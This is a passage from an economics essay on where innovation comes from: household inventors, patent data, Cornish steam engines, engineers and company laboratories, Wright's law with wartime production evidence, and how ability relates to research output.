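Arora and colleagues' statistical model gives a larger effect, a fall to about 9%. In the same model, losing customers as a source would reduce the number of innovating firms by 19%, and losing specialists by 10%. The model assumes that firms which lose one source turn to the remaining options in proportion to their present popularity. Because not innovating is the most popular option, most of these firms stop innovating. This is a strong assumption, and the results don't account for how much the firms' products are worth. The firms' own answers are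 more convincing, and suggest that a manufacturer's researchers often couldn't replace what customers and others contribute.

### What people invent at home

Eric von Hippel's theory that people solve problems where the hard-to-transfer information already is implies that consumers, as well as businesses, should invent things. Von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers measured how many do in *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2010), using what they describe as the first survey of its kind on a representative national sample. Interviewers asked British adults whether they had created or modified any product for their own use in the previous three years, and asked for details because people have very different ideas of what counts.

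| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,173 |
| Claimed at least one innovation | 365 |
| Had not copied a product already on sale or done it as part of a job | 166 |
| Had made something with a new element of their own | 104 |

The last stage removed people who, for example, had only installed a manufacturer's software update. The 104 who remained were 8.9% of the sample. Von Hippel and colleagues had contacted more men and more graduates than a random sample would include, because a pilot study had found more innovators among them. After correcting for this, they estimated that 6.1% of British adults, or nearly 2.9 million people, had innovated in the previous three years. The margin of error runs from 4.7% to 7.5%.

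One man fixed a large metal hook to a fishing rod to pull down treetops and cut them. A parent coloured the two halves of a clock face differently to teach the children "past" and "to". Another person rewired a washing machine's timer so that the machine would only spin. Craft and workshop tools made up 23% of the innovations, sports and hobbies 20%, and medical devices 2%. Nine out of ten innovators worked entirely alone.

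Only 15% of the people in the original sample answered, and inventive people might have been keener than others to talk about innovation. To check this, the team asked three groups in the Netherlands the same questions. After screening, 7.0% of ordinary adults were innovators, compared with 13.5% of engineers and 30.2% of people who had recently applied for a patent as private individuals. Patent applicants were harder to reach but less likely to refuse once reached, so the three groups' response rates were almost the same, between 31% and 35%. These similar rates make a large bias unlikely. The Dutch figure for ordinary adults is close to the British one.

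Enthusiasts innovate much more than the general public. Von Hippel and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of extreme sports participants had created or modified equipment, and another in which 64% of sailors in one class of racing dinghy had. Miranda and Zolas (2021), in *Measuring the Impact of Household Innovation Using Administrative Data*, question whether such results apply even to other users of the same products, because several of these studies drew their subjects from club websites and competition lists.

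### Whether households outspend companies

From the British survey, von Hippel and colleagues estimated that households spent £3.2 billion a year developing consumer products, compared with the £2.2 billion that British companies spent on consumer-product R&D.

The average innovator spent 4.8 days and £101 on the most recent project. The team valued each day at £114, the average gross salary, and multiplied each person's spending by the number of innovations that person reported. The average was £1,098 a year per innovator. Multiplying this by 2.9 million people gives the £3.2 billion.

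Most of this is unpaid time. The average innovator spends 7.1 days a year, worth £809 at £114 a day, and £289 in money. Across all innovators, the money comes to about £0.8 billion a year. The team defends its valuation of time by noting that economists normally price time at what people could have earned, and that these innovators were better educated than average and would probably have earned more. This is reasonable for time people would otherwise have spent working, but less so if they enjoy tinkering and would otherwise have watched television.

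Another difficulty is that the screening covered only each person's latest innovation. The validated innovators reported an average of eight innovations in three years, and von Hippel and colleagues counted all of them, but counted none from people whose latest innovation had failed the screening. They call this approach cautious and say the total would be higher if valid projects were scattered randomly among everyone who claimed an innovation.

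The estimate would be lower on the team's own figures. The 104 validated innovators reported about 832 projects, and the other 261 people reported about 1,357. If all these projects were valid at the same rate as the latest ones (104 in 365), there would be about 624 valid projects, a quarter fewer than the 832 the team counted.

The next table shows how the comparison changes with these assumptions. The assumption in the second row is that spending falls in proportion to the number of projects.

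| Estimate | £ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Households, as published | 3.2 |
| Households, if valid projects are scattered randomly | 2.4 |
| Households, with time at half the average wage | 2.0 |
| Households, money only | 0.8 |
| Companies' R&D on consumer products | 2.2 |

Even without these changes, the published figure has a margin of error from £1.3 billion to £5.8 billion, because it is based on 104 people, a few of whom spent far more than the rest. The survey therefore can't establish that households spend more than companies.

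The figure for companies is also uncertain. The team took all British business R&D, £11.3 billion in 2007, and assigned part of it to consumer products according to how much of each industry's output went to households. This excludes the foreign research behind imported cars, phones and televisions, which British consumers use as much as domestic products. Still, the survey shows that household innovation is large enough to matter and that official statistics had left it out entirely.

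### Effort and results

Spending measures effort, and the same effort can produce very different results. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that household innovators put in 97,800 person-years annually, compared with about 22,300 for full-time staff who develop consumer products for companies. Companies would match the households' output if their staff achieved 4.4 times as much per year of work, which is plausible given the staff's training and equipment. Von Hippel's team accepts that professionals may be more skilled on average, but argues that consumers have more varied knowledge, which can help solve problems. The team also cites a study of whitewater kayaking in which the most advanced users developed important innovations more efficiently than manufacturers did.

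Duplication is a bigger weakness. The screening removed an innovation if the person knew of an equivalent on sale, so "new" here means new to the inventor. If 2,000 parents independently colour in a clock face, the survey counts 2,000 innovations and the effort behind each, but the world has gained one idea. Companies can duplicate each other's research too, but they can learn of it from patents, trade magazines and competitors' products. Household innovators mostly work alone and may never find out that someone else had the same idea.

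Most household innovations also have only one user, which makes this worse. As far as their inventors knew, only 17% of the validated innovations had been adopted by anyone else, in some cases perhaps by a single neighbour. About a third of the innovators had shared the details with other people or firms. Only 2% had protected their innovation with a patent or other intellectual property right, so cost and secrecy probably did not stop the unadopted innovations from spreading. Many of them may have been useful only to their inventors.

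Von Hippel and colleagues have a good reply to this. Users tend to innovate first when nobody knows whether a market exists, because they only have to meet their own needs. Other users copy and improve the most useful designs, a few start small firms, and large manufacturers enter once demand is obvious. On this account, most household innovations should never spread, and the important question is how many successful products began as household innovations.

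Studies of successful products suggest that users invented many of them, at least in some fields. Von Hippel's 1976 study of scientific instruments traced commercially successful innovations to their origins by interviewing people in the industry. According to Miranda and Zolas's summary, users had invented, prototyped and tested a large percentage of these innovations, and manufacturers had mainly improved the engineering. Sonali Shah later found the same for new sporting equipment, whose inventors tended to be young and often started businesses.

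These results are compatible with the weak diffusion in the household survey. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that British households carry out 7.8 million projects a year. If one in 100,000 led to a commercial product, that would still be 78 a year, and some industries might get most of their new ideas from such projects.

But users are unusually well placed to innovate in instruments and sports equipment, and most instrument users are professional researchers. Athletes spend hundreds of hours with their equipment and can feel immediately whether a change has helped. Consumers are unlikely to have originated a similar share of new plastics or vaccines.

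### Patents from households

Patents let researchers compare the value of many more inventions than any survey does. Miranda and Zolas examined 1.29 million US patents granted to domestic inventors between 2000 and 2011. They counted a patent as a household innovation if an individual owned it or the inventor had not assigned it to anybody. About one patent in six met this definition.

Later patents cite household patents 27% to 33% less often, after allowing for the type of technology and the year. Household patents are also about half as likely to be "radical", meaning that they draw on unusual sources and later inventors build on them. Weighting every patent by its average number of citations reduces the household share from about one in six to one in nine. Counting only radical patents reduces it to about one in eleven.

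Households' share therefore falls when we allow for quality, but it doesn't collapse. The radical household patents include a system that sends drivers traffic information and a device for securing surgical stitches. Household patents did especially well in computing and communications, where those owned by a named individual had about as many citations as patents owned by firms.

Household patents generate little revenue relative to the size of the economy. Miranda and Zolas estimate very roughly that the patents from a single year might bring in $7.2 billion to $8.2 billion, in 2000 dollars. That is less than a tenth of 1% of American national income at the time, which was around $10 trillion. Few household inventors tried to build a business around their patent, but the businesses they did build earned more than similar one-person firms and were more than twice as likely to hire an employee.

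Patent records can both understate and overstate the wider population's contribution. They omit nearly everything in the British survey, where only 2% of innovators had any formal protection. The unpatented innovations are probably worth less on average, but there are about fifty of them for every protected one. Miranda and Zolas also could not tell whether people had invented in their spare time or at work. Their household inventors therefore include a professional researcher who patents a device she built in her garage, and an employee whose company had not yet registered its ownership when the patent was granted.

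### What productivity figures miss

Von Hippel and colleagues argue that ignoring household innovation makes formal research look more productive than it is. Suppose a kayaker spends three years perfecting a new hull, and a manufacturer then spends £10,000 turning it into a product that adds £100,000 to the industry's output. The official figures include the £10,000 and the £100,000 but not the three years. An economist who compares the two sums will attribute the whole gain to the manufacturer's R&D. If this happens often, some of the 0.4 points of annual TFP growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to research came from users.

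Nobody has measured how often this happens. Household innovators, in turn, start from things that researchers developed, as the man who rewired his washing machine did. In many cases the user and the researcher depended on each other, so dividing the credit requires the same kind of rule that was needed in the solar study.

Most household innovation doesn't affect measured productivity. If a better tree-cutting tool saves its owner an hour of free time, productivity statistics don't include that hour. The saving enters TFP only if a firm sells the tool or a professional gardener uses it. Household innovators could therefore improve life for millions of people and still contribute almost nothing to the growth that forecasters are trying to explain.

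Outside research, the people most likely to affect that growth are workers who improve how their own employers make things, but the main surveys largely leave them out. Arora and colleagues asked only about products, not production methods. Von Hippel and colleagues removed 44 people whose innovation had been part of a job. A welder who finds a way to join two plates in half the time appears in neither survey and is unlikely to hold a patent on three continents. If thousands of welders do this every year, their contribution would be visible only in the cost records of particular industries.

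## Who invented and improved major technologies

Workers like the welder missing from those surveys do appear in the histories of some technologies, because people who paid for fuel or labour often recorded how much their machines used. These histories also show that invention has moved towards trained specialists over the past 250 years, and that many of these specialists moved into laboratories in the twentieth century. Engineers and workers outside research departments seem to have kept a larger role in the long process of improving inventions, though its size is hard to measure.

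### How Cornish engineers improved the steam engine

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, flooded unless somebody kept pumping them out. In the eighteenth century their owners began to do this with steam engines. The coal had to come by sea from Wales, so they cared a great deal about fuel. They judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives these figures:

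| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Thomas Newcomen's design, as improved by John Smeaton in 1772 | 9.5 |
| James Watt's engine, first version | 18 |
| James Watt's engine, mature version | 26 |
| Average Cornish engine, around 1821 | 28 |
| Average Cornish engine, by 1844 | over 50 |
| Best Cornish engines, by 1844 | over 100 |

Two well-known individuals made the early improvements to the steam engine. Smeaton built a small model of Newcomen's engine and varied one part at a time until he found the best combination, work that would probably count as R&D today. Watt added a separate condenser, so the engine no longer had to heat and cool its cylinder on every stroke.

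Watt patented the condenser in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged Cornish mines a third of what the mines saved on coal compared with using a Newcomen engine. They also refused to license the invention to local engineers who wanted to build on it, such as Jonathan Hornblower, who developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781.

Progress remained stalled for about a decade after the patent expired. The mine owners were content to stop paying royalties, and they neglected their engines. In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. Its first editor was Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, and the reports continued until 1904. If an engineer at one mine raised the steam pressure and the duty went up, engineers at other mines could read about it and try raising the pressure a little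 further.

William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the Cornish engine in 1844, attributed the gains since 1821 to higher steam pressure, larger boilers, better pumps and great care to prevent heat loss. The changes had come so gradually that he found it difficult to say who had made them.

The economic historian Robert Allen uses the term "collective invention" for a process in which rival firms freely share technical information and each makes small improvements to a shared design. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. Ironmakers there spent little on research, but they told competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well these worked. The furnaces became taller and the air blown into them hotter, which saved fuel.

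Sharing made sense in Cornwall for several reasons. Nobody understood the science well enough to predict how an engine would perform, so experience at other mines was the best guide. Investors often held shares in more than one mine, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good published record helped an engineer win the next. Many people in Cornwall also disliked patents after their experience with Boulton and Watt.

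Nuvolari credits the reports with markedly accelerating progress. This is plausible but hard to prove, because Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type in 1812, only a year after the reports began, and left others free to copy it. The gains after 1821 are better evidence for the value of small improvements, because the basic design was already settled. As the average duty rose from 28 million to 50 million, the coal a typical engine needed to pump the same amount of water fell by about 44%.

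Hardly any of this shows up in patent records, so measuring innovation by patents would suggest that Cornwall contributed almost nothing to steam power. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British patents for steam engines between 1750 and 1852, and eight of those came before the reports began.

The case is good evidence that people can greatly improve a technology without a research department. It is weaker evidence that the wider population improves technology, because specialists designed the engines. Thousands of miners depended on the pumps, but there is no sign in Nuvolari's account that the miners did much to improve them.

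### A skilled minority

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, thinks that a small part of the population drove most of the technological progress of the Industrial Revolution, but that these people mainly worked in trades and workshops. He has called them a "small and pivotal elite of engineers, mechanics and chemists".

In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) distinguish macro-inventions, which are major new ideas, from the micro-inventions that make them productive and profitable. They argue that one of Britain's advantages was its supply of highly skilled craftsmen who could adapt, install and adjust new machines. On this view, an inventor in a country without such craftsmen might have an equally good idea but gain little from it.

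If Mokyr is right, a region's growth should depend more on its most knowledgeable people than on the average person's education. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested this for France in "Human Capital and Industrialization" (2015). They used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century reference work, to estimate how many people in each city had a serious interest in advanced knowledge.

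Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that cities with more subscribers to the Encyclopédie per head grew faster once France began to industrialise. Literacy, a measure of ordinary people's education, was higher in places that were already more developed, but it did not predict later growth. Using a survey of French firms in the 1840s, they also found that a strong local elite was associated with higher productivity in industries where technology was changing quickly.

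Subscribing to an encyclopedia is only a rough sign of technical skill, and many subscribers were officials, clergymen and lawyers who never improved a machine. They may have financed people who did, or simply lived in cities that were open to new ideas. The study supports the view that an educated minority mattered, but it does not show what that minority did.

In *The Rise of the Engineer*, Hanlon (2022) measured engineers' share of British patents, using the occupations that inventors gave when they applied and linking patents by the same person. Engineers held almost no patents before 1760, but accounted for around 10% in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20% by the 1840s and just under 30% by the 1860s.

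Engineers also patented more than other people. Between 1700 and 1849 they averaged 2.1 patents each, compared with about 1.5 for textile manufacturers. Their inventions also seem to have been better. Under rules introduced in 1852, an owner had to pay £50 to keep a patent beyond three years, when a full-time worker earned about £33 a year. Owners renewed only 18% of patents, but they were 4.6 percentage points more likely to renew an engineer's patent than a patent by someone who was neither an engineer nor a manufacturer.

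One explanation is that the ablest inventors chose to become engineers. Hanlon checked this by following people who changed occupation. Joseph Bramah, for example, appears in the patent records first as a cabinet maker, then as an engine maker, and from 1795 as an engineer, with inventions that included a hydraulic press and a machine for numbering banknotes. People like him produced 0.07 to 0.27 more patents a year after they began to call themselves engineers, depending on how Hanlon treated the year of the change. The average was 0.32 patents a year.

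This rules out fixed differences in talent as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that becoming an engineer made people more inventive. A cabinet maker might have started calling himself an engineer because he had begun to invent full time.

Hanlon suggests that growth accelerated because people began to specialise in invention. Adam Smith had argued that workers get more done when each concentrates on one task, and Hanlon applies the same reasoning to invention in a version of Romer's growth model. In the model, the economy can move from slow to fast growth once enough people specialise in designing new things. This fits the timing in Britain, where engineers became common as productivity growth accelerated.

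But growth also helped create the engineering profession, which explains some of the link between the two. According to the historians Hanlon quotes, large construction projects were too rare before 1760 to employ a body of trained engineers. The canals, docks and harbours of the following decades gave engineers steady work.

A comparison with France gives the theory some support. French engineers also produced more and better patents than other inventors, but their numbers did not rise sharply between 1791 and 1843. Many of the engineers who patented in France had come from Britain. Manufacturers continued to dominate French patenting, as they had in Britain a century earlier. France and Britain differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the engineers mattered.

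It is debatable whether these engineers count as professional researchers. Hanlon calls them professional inventors, and "design" is the verb that most distinguishes their biographies from those of manufacturers and scientists. But "build", "construct" and "survey" also rank high. Watt supervised the installation of his engines, and Smeaton worked as a civil engineer. A present-day statistician would probably class part of their work as R&D and the rest as ordinary engineering. Professional researchers were already responsible for a substantial minority of British patents by 1840 if all of this work counts as research, but their share was close to zero if the term covers only people employed mainly to do research.

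Most patents in this period came from people who were not engineers. Manufacturers of various kinds account for about 38% of Hanlon's records for 1700 to 1849, compared with 14% for engineers. Another 20% belong to men who described themselves as gentlemen or esquires, many of whom probably invented as a hobby.

### Independent inventors and company laboratories

The United States went through a similar change much later. For *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), a working paper from Harvard's Growth Lab, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues digitised about 1.6 million American patents. They matched inventors to census records, which list their occupations, and matched patent owners to surveys of industrial research laboratories.

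Manual workers and mechanics dominated American invention in the nineteenth century. Engineers quickly took over in the 1920s. By the 1940s they produced 25% of patents, although they made up only 0.7% of the workforce. The average engineer therefore produced about 47 times as many patents as the average worker in other occupations, but those other workers still produced three quarters of the total.

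Company laboratories explain part of the change. German dye makers pioneered them in the 1870s and 1880s, and large American firms began copying them around 1900. Hartog and colleagues mention several things that helped: mergers had created companies big enough to use an improvement across a large volume of production, more people were going to university, and the First World War then cut off supplies of German chemicals, which made industrial research look like a national duty.

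By 1940, about 40% of engineers' patents came from firms with a known research laboratory. Engineers produced 25% of all patents, so engineers at these firms accounted for roughly one patent in ten. Patents by chemists and others at the same firms would add to that share.

Even this measure of laboratories is rough. Hartog and colleagues count a patent as "lab-based" if the company that owned it ran a laboratory, so an invention by one of the company's machine operators would count. But the surveys covered only the most prominent laboratories, and the team could match only 2,504 of these 7,990 to patent owners. On balance, they think their results understate the importance of laboratories.

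Laboratories also changed whom inventors worked with. A typical nineteenth-century team might have paired a machinist with a factory hand, and inventors often worked with relatives. After 1920, teams increasingly consisted of people with similar advanced training, such as two engineers from different branches or a chemist and a chemical engineer. Almost all the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945 happened inside firms.

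To judge how original a patent was, Hartog and colleagues checked whether it combined types of technology that no earlier patent had combined. About 5.4% of patents between 1856 and 1945 did so. The share was 3.3 percentage points higher for teams at firms with laboratories than for non-engineers who invented alone and outside a firm. Teams outside firms had no such advantage. Patents that other researchers have identified as breakthroughs are 84% more likely to contain a new combination, though not every new combination is useful.

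Amateurs may have found it harder to keep up because inventors apparently came to need more time to learn what they had to know, which is easier to find for somebody who is paid to learn. Among people born between 1840 and 1879, inventors in their thirties used technologies no newer than those used by inventors in their teens and twenties. Among those born between 1900 and 1919, the newest technology in a patent was about three months more recent for each additional year of the inventor's age.

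Tom Nicholas of Harvard Business School argues in "The Role of Independent Inventors in U.S. Technological Development, 1880–1930" (2010) that independent inventors remained an important source of new technology throughout that period, even after research laboratories arrived. They could specialise in inventing because the United States had an active market in patents, with lawyers, agents and trade journals that helped them find buyers.

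An independent inventor of this kind was often a professional. Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park belonged to him rather than to a manufacturing company, but its staff were paid to develop new technology. The survival of independent inventors is therefore good evidence against the idea that only big companies could invent, but much weaker evidence about how far invention depended on people who mainly did something else.

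Company teams' lead in originality shrank after 1945, and by the last quarter of the twentieth century they were less likely than teams outside firms to patent a radically new combination. Hartog and colleagues suggest that companies moved towards smaller improvements and left more of the basic research to universities. Companies and universities both employ professional researchers, so this change did not necessarily reduce the research share. In the survey of valuable patents described earlier, almost two thirds of the American inventors worked in stand-alone R&D units.

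Professional researchers' contribution to patented inventions has clearly grown since the eighteenth century, so an estimate of their share based on the age of steam would be too low for a modern economy. But the Cornish engines show that patents can miss a lot of improvement, and they may still do so today.

### Small changes at DuPont

In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Samuel Hollander looked for such improvements in the rayon plants of DuPont, the American chemical company. Over several decades, DuPont had become much more efficient at producing rayon, an artificial fibre made from plant material. Hollander used the company's records to work out which changes had lowered its costs.

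He distinguished savings due to new technology from savings due to other causes, such as higher production volume. He then classified each technical change as major or minor by how difficult it would have seemed to skilled people beforehand. In most of the plants, minor changes produced more of the savings from new technology than major changes did. Many of the minor changes came from engineers and technical staff who worked with the plants, and relatively few came from formal research on fundamentally new processes.

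This is some of the best evidence for the importance of small improvements, because Hollander could connect particular changes to particular savings. He also suggested that the small changes depended on earlier large ones. After a major change created a new process, engineers could refine it for years, but eventually they would have less left to improve. If he was right, the savings from minor changes depended partly on the people who made the major one.

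The study covers one product at one company, and DuPont was not typical. Its Experimental Station was one of the country's leading company laboratories, so its plant engineers could get help from researchers more easily than most. Some of the technical staff who made minor improvements might also count as professional researchers under the OECD's rules. Hollander's result is therefore stronger evidence about the size of improvements than about who made them.

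### Wright's law

Few companies have records as detailed as DuPont's, so economists more often compare a product's cost with its cumulative output, the total number of units made so far. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane fell in a regular way as a plant produced more of them. Wright's law generalises this, holding that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles.

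Suppose a factory's thousandth bicycle costs £100 to make, and that costs fall by 20% with each doubling:

| Bicycles made so far | Cost of the next one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | £100 |
| 2,000 | £80 |
| 4,000 | £64 |
| 8,000 | £51 |
| 16,000 | £41 |
| 1,024,000 | £11 |

As an equation:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The exponent b determines how fast cost falls as output grows. Doubling output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% fall per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

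In this example, making the second thousand bicycles lowers the cost by £20, but lowering it by another £16 requires making two thousand more. A factory that always makes 1,000 a year would take one year to achieve the first reduction and two years to achieve the second. Costs fall at a steady yearly rate only if production keeps growing. If cumulative output doubles every five years, a 20% fall per doubling is about 4.4% a year.

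The usual explanation is learning by doing. Workers get quicker with practice, and managers find better ways to organise the work. Psychologists have found similar patterns in the time people take to roll cigars or read upside-down text. If practice were the whole explanation, making researchers faster would do little to reduce the cost of an existing product, and producing more of it would be the way to lower that cost sooner.

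### Why costs might fall without learning

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) explain in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that a correlation between falling costs and rising cumulative output can't by itself establish that production experience lowers costs. People usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so the two could move together even if experience had no effect on costs.

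They illustrate the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Four things matter in it:

- a, the percentage by which cost would fall each year without any production experience
- b, the true effect of experience, as in Wright's law
- d, the yearly growth in demand that has nothing to do with price
- ε (epsilon), the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%

If output grows steadily, somebody who plots cost against cumulative output will measure this exponent:

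measured exponent = (a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect, so b is 0. Discoveries in other industries reduce the cost by 5% a year, demand would grow by 10% a year at a constant price, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%. Sales then grow by about 15% a year, and the measured exponent is:

(5% + 0) / (5% + 10%) = 0.33

An exponent of 0.33 means that cost falls by about 21% with each doubling. The data would look almost exactly like the bicycle example, although nobody had learned anything from production. A government could not lower the cost of bicycles by paying the factory to make more of them. The formula gives the true value of b only when a is zero, meaning that only experience lowers the cost.

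Economists can try to solve this by adding a time trend to the equation, to separate gradual technological progress from the effect of experience. But when production grows at a steady rate, cumulative output also grows at a nearly steady rate. The two explanations then make nearly the same predictions, and small changes in method can greatly change how much of the fall economists attribute to each. In some studies of renewable energy, adding a time trend made most of the apparent effect of experience disappear.

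### American weapons production in the Second World War

Lafond and colleagues looked for a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. During the Second World War, the United States made about two thirds of the military equipment that both sides produced, and its orders depended mainly on events on the battlefield. In 1940 the government had 12 criteria for choosing contractors, including price. By March 1942 it had only three, starting with speed of delivery, and price was not among them.

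Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply in the spring of 1944, so cumulative output did not grow at a constant rate. The hours of labour needed for each car kept falling even after the cut. This suggests that the improvement did not depend on making many cars each month, though the passage of time could still explain it.

To separate experience from time, Lafond and colleagues needed many products with different production histories. They assembled three sets of data:

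- monthly figures on labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles
- an early and a late cost for 523 military products
- monthly price indices for 10 branches or groupings of the War Department

They concluded that experience and a general time trend each contributed about half of the average fall in cost. By that estimate, if a product became 20% cheaper during the war, about 10 percentage points came from growth in its own cumulative output, and the rest would have happened anyway.

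Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft by then and built some 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that earlier experience with each model was equal to a fifth of its wartime production. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter of which 680 were built during the war, this meant adding 136 aircraft. Experience with other aircraft surely helped manufacturers build the P-61, but nobody knows whether it helped as much as building 136 of them or only 20.

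Wartime conditions could also have made the effect of experience either smaller or larger than it is in peacetime. The government renegotiated contracts according to what a product had actually cost, so manufacturers had less reason to save money than they would have in a competitive market. But they did have reason to produce more with the workers and machines available, because many factories were already working at full capacity.

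The average also combines products that became much cheaper as output grew with others whose cost hardly changed. Lafond and colleagues cite a detailed study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, which found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed. They did not find this in their larger collection of products, but the B-17 result is a reason for caution in applying the half-and-half split to a single technology.

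### What counts as experience

The experience half and the time-trend half can each include work by both researchers and the wider population. For the experience half, Lafond and colleagues measured the effect of everything that grows with a product's cumulative output, including workers getting better at their jobs and any research the manufacturer does on that product as production grows. The time trend includes research in other industries, along with improvements that factory workers made elsewhere and that later spread.

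Earlier studies of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, show that economists can easily mistake the effects of new equipment for the effects of practice. Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning from production. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that much of this apparent learning was due to added machinery. The rate of improvement also varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered.

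How much of the fall in solar panel costs is credited to learning depends on what counts as learning. Under Wright's law, if costs fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the 27-fold fall between 1980 and 2012 would take almost 15 doublings. A simple experience curve would attribute the whole fall to those doublings, but Kavlak and colleagues attributed 59% to research, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing.

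These shares do not contradict the wartime result, even though 7% is far below a half, because Kavlak and colleagues defined learning much more narrowly. As solar companies sold more panels, they did more research and built larger plants. The wartime method would count at least some of the savings from both as experience. It is the better test of whether more production makes things cheaper, but it can't show who was responsible, so Kavlak and colleagues' method is more useful for finding out what kind of work lowered the cost.

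Research can also improve a product before anyone makes it commercially. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied technologies at this stage and found that many had improved considerably. Learning from commercial production can't explain these improvements, so experience curves that begin with the first sales leave them out. Professional researchers probably do most of the work during this period.

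Once production begins, research and experience often support each other. A study of the chemical industry by Gavin Sinclair and others, which Lafond and colleagues also review, found that cost followed cumulative output most closely for products whose manufacturers had run research projects specifically to improve production. Sinclair and his colleagues argued that past production affects how much a company can gain from further research. A company that sells 10,000 tonnes of a chemical a year saves ten times as much from the same cut in cost per tonne as one that sells 1,000 tonnes, so it can afford to employ more people to look for such cuts.

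## How much ability raises research output

Forecasts about AI often assume that AI researchers will be both more numerous and smarter than human ones. The researcher speed-up, m, depends on how much more research people get done when they are smarter. Nobody has run an experiment that raised the ability of all of a country's researchers, so economists mostly compare people who already differ in ability.

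Such comparisons often use the standard deviation, which measures how widely people are spread around the average. If test scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 44 scores more than two.

### Mathematical Olympiads and later research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They recorded who earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much each person published and how often other mathematicians cited the work. Studies of genius often start from people who succeeded, so they leave out equally able people who did not. Following every participant avoids this problem.

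The average participant scored 16 points out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. When Agarwal and Gaule compared people from the same country and the same year's contest, each extra point went with:

- a chance of a mathematics doctorate that was 1 percentage point higher
- 2.6% more publications
- 4.3% more citations

Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

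Much of the link between scores and publications reflects who becomes a mathematician, since only 22% of participants earned a doctorate in the subject. Career choice explains about three quarters of the link if the rest published nothing in mathematics and the extra mathematicians among higher scorers were as productive as the others. Among those who became mathematicians, an extra 11 points would then go with very roughly 40% more publications and 75% more citations. This is a large effect given that even the weakest participants were among the best students in their countries.

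The differences are much bigger for exceptional achievements. Olympiad gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. They didn't necessarily produce fifty times as much, because mathematicians award at most four Fields Medals every four years, so a small advantage can decide who wins. The ratio is also imprecise because fewer than a dozen Olympiad participants in the study won the medal.

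The main confounder is interest in mathematics. Teenagers who love the subject practise more, score higher and are more likely to make a career of it, even if they are no more able than others. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's problem-solving capacity, whether innate or gained through practice. They could test another explanation, that a medal itself helps a career, by comparing people who had just reached the score for a medal, or for a better one, with people who had just missed it. The medal made no clear difference to their careers, though the estimates are imprecise.

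Circumstances also matter a great deal. Participants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than participants from rich countries with the same score. They also had about 29% fewer publications and 43% fewer citations. (Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56%, which are differences in logarithms.) An able person without a good university or a salary may therefore contribute little to research.

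### Test scores and invention in Finland

Olympiad participants are too unusual to show how ability affects invention in the wider population. Finland has better data, because its army tests the intelligence of most young men. *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores to European patent records. It used the visuospatial part of the test, in which conscripts complete visual patterns, because that part probably depends less on schooling than the verbal and numerical parts.

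Men with the highest scores were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men in the middle. The probability rose increasingly steeply towards the top, partly because the team ranked people by percentile. The step from the 50th percentile to the 60th is only a quarter of a standard deviation, while the step from the 89th to the 99th is more than one. If the top scorers were two standard deviations above the middle, a constant factor of about 2.3 for each standard deviation would produce a similar gap.

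Parents are the main confounder. Educated parents may have children who score higher and also teach them skills that inventors need or encourage them to study engineering. In *Parental Education and Invention* (2023), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues studied 1.45 million Finns, including 9,844 inventors. To isolate the effect of parents' education, they used the distance between each parent's birthplace and the nearest university when the parent was 19, because people who grow up near a university are more likely to attend one for reasons that have little to do with their ability. They found that having a parent with a master's degree substantially raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor.

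But parents do not fully explain the effect of test scores. The effect remained when the 2017 study compared brothers of similar age, who have the same parents and usually the same schools. Brothers can still differ in their interests, so some of the effect may not be due to ability.

Even so, a high score is far from enough to make somebody an inventor. The team estimated that if everybody scored in the top tenth, the probability of inventing would rise by 183%. About 1.2% of Finnish men in the later study were inventors, so the share would rise to only about 3.4%. Agarwal and Gaule describe the Finnish correlation between ability and inventing as relatively weak. It also concerns whether people invent at all, not how much more an existing researcher would achieve with greater ability.

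### When a star scientist dies

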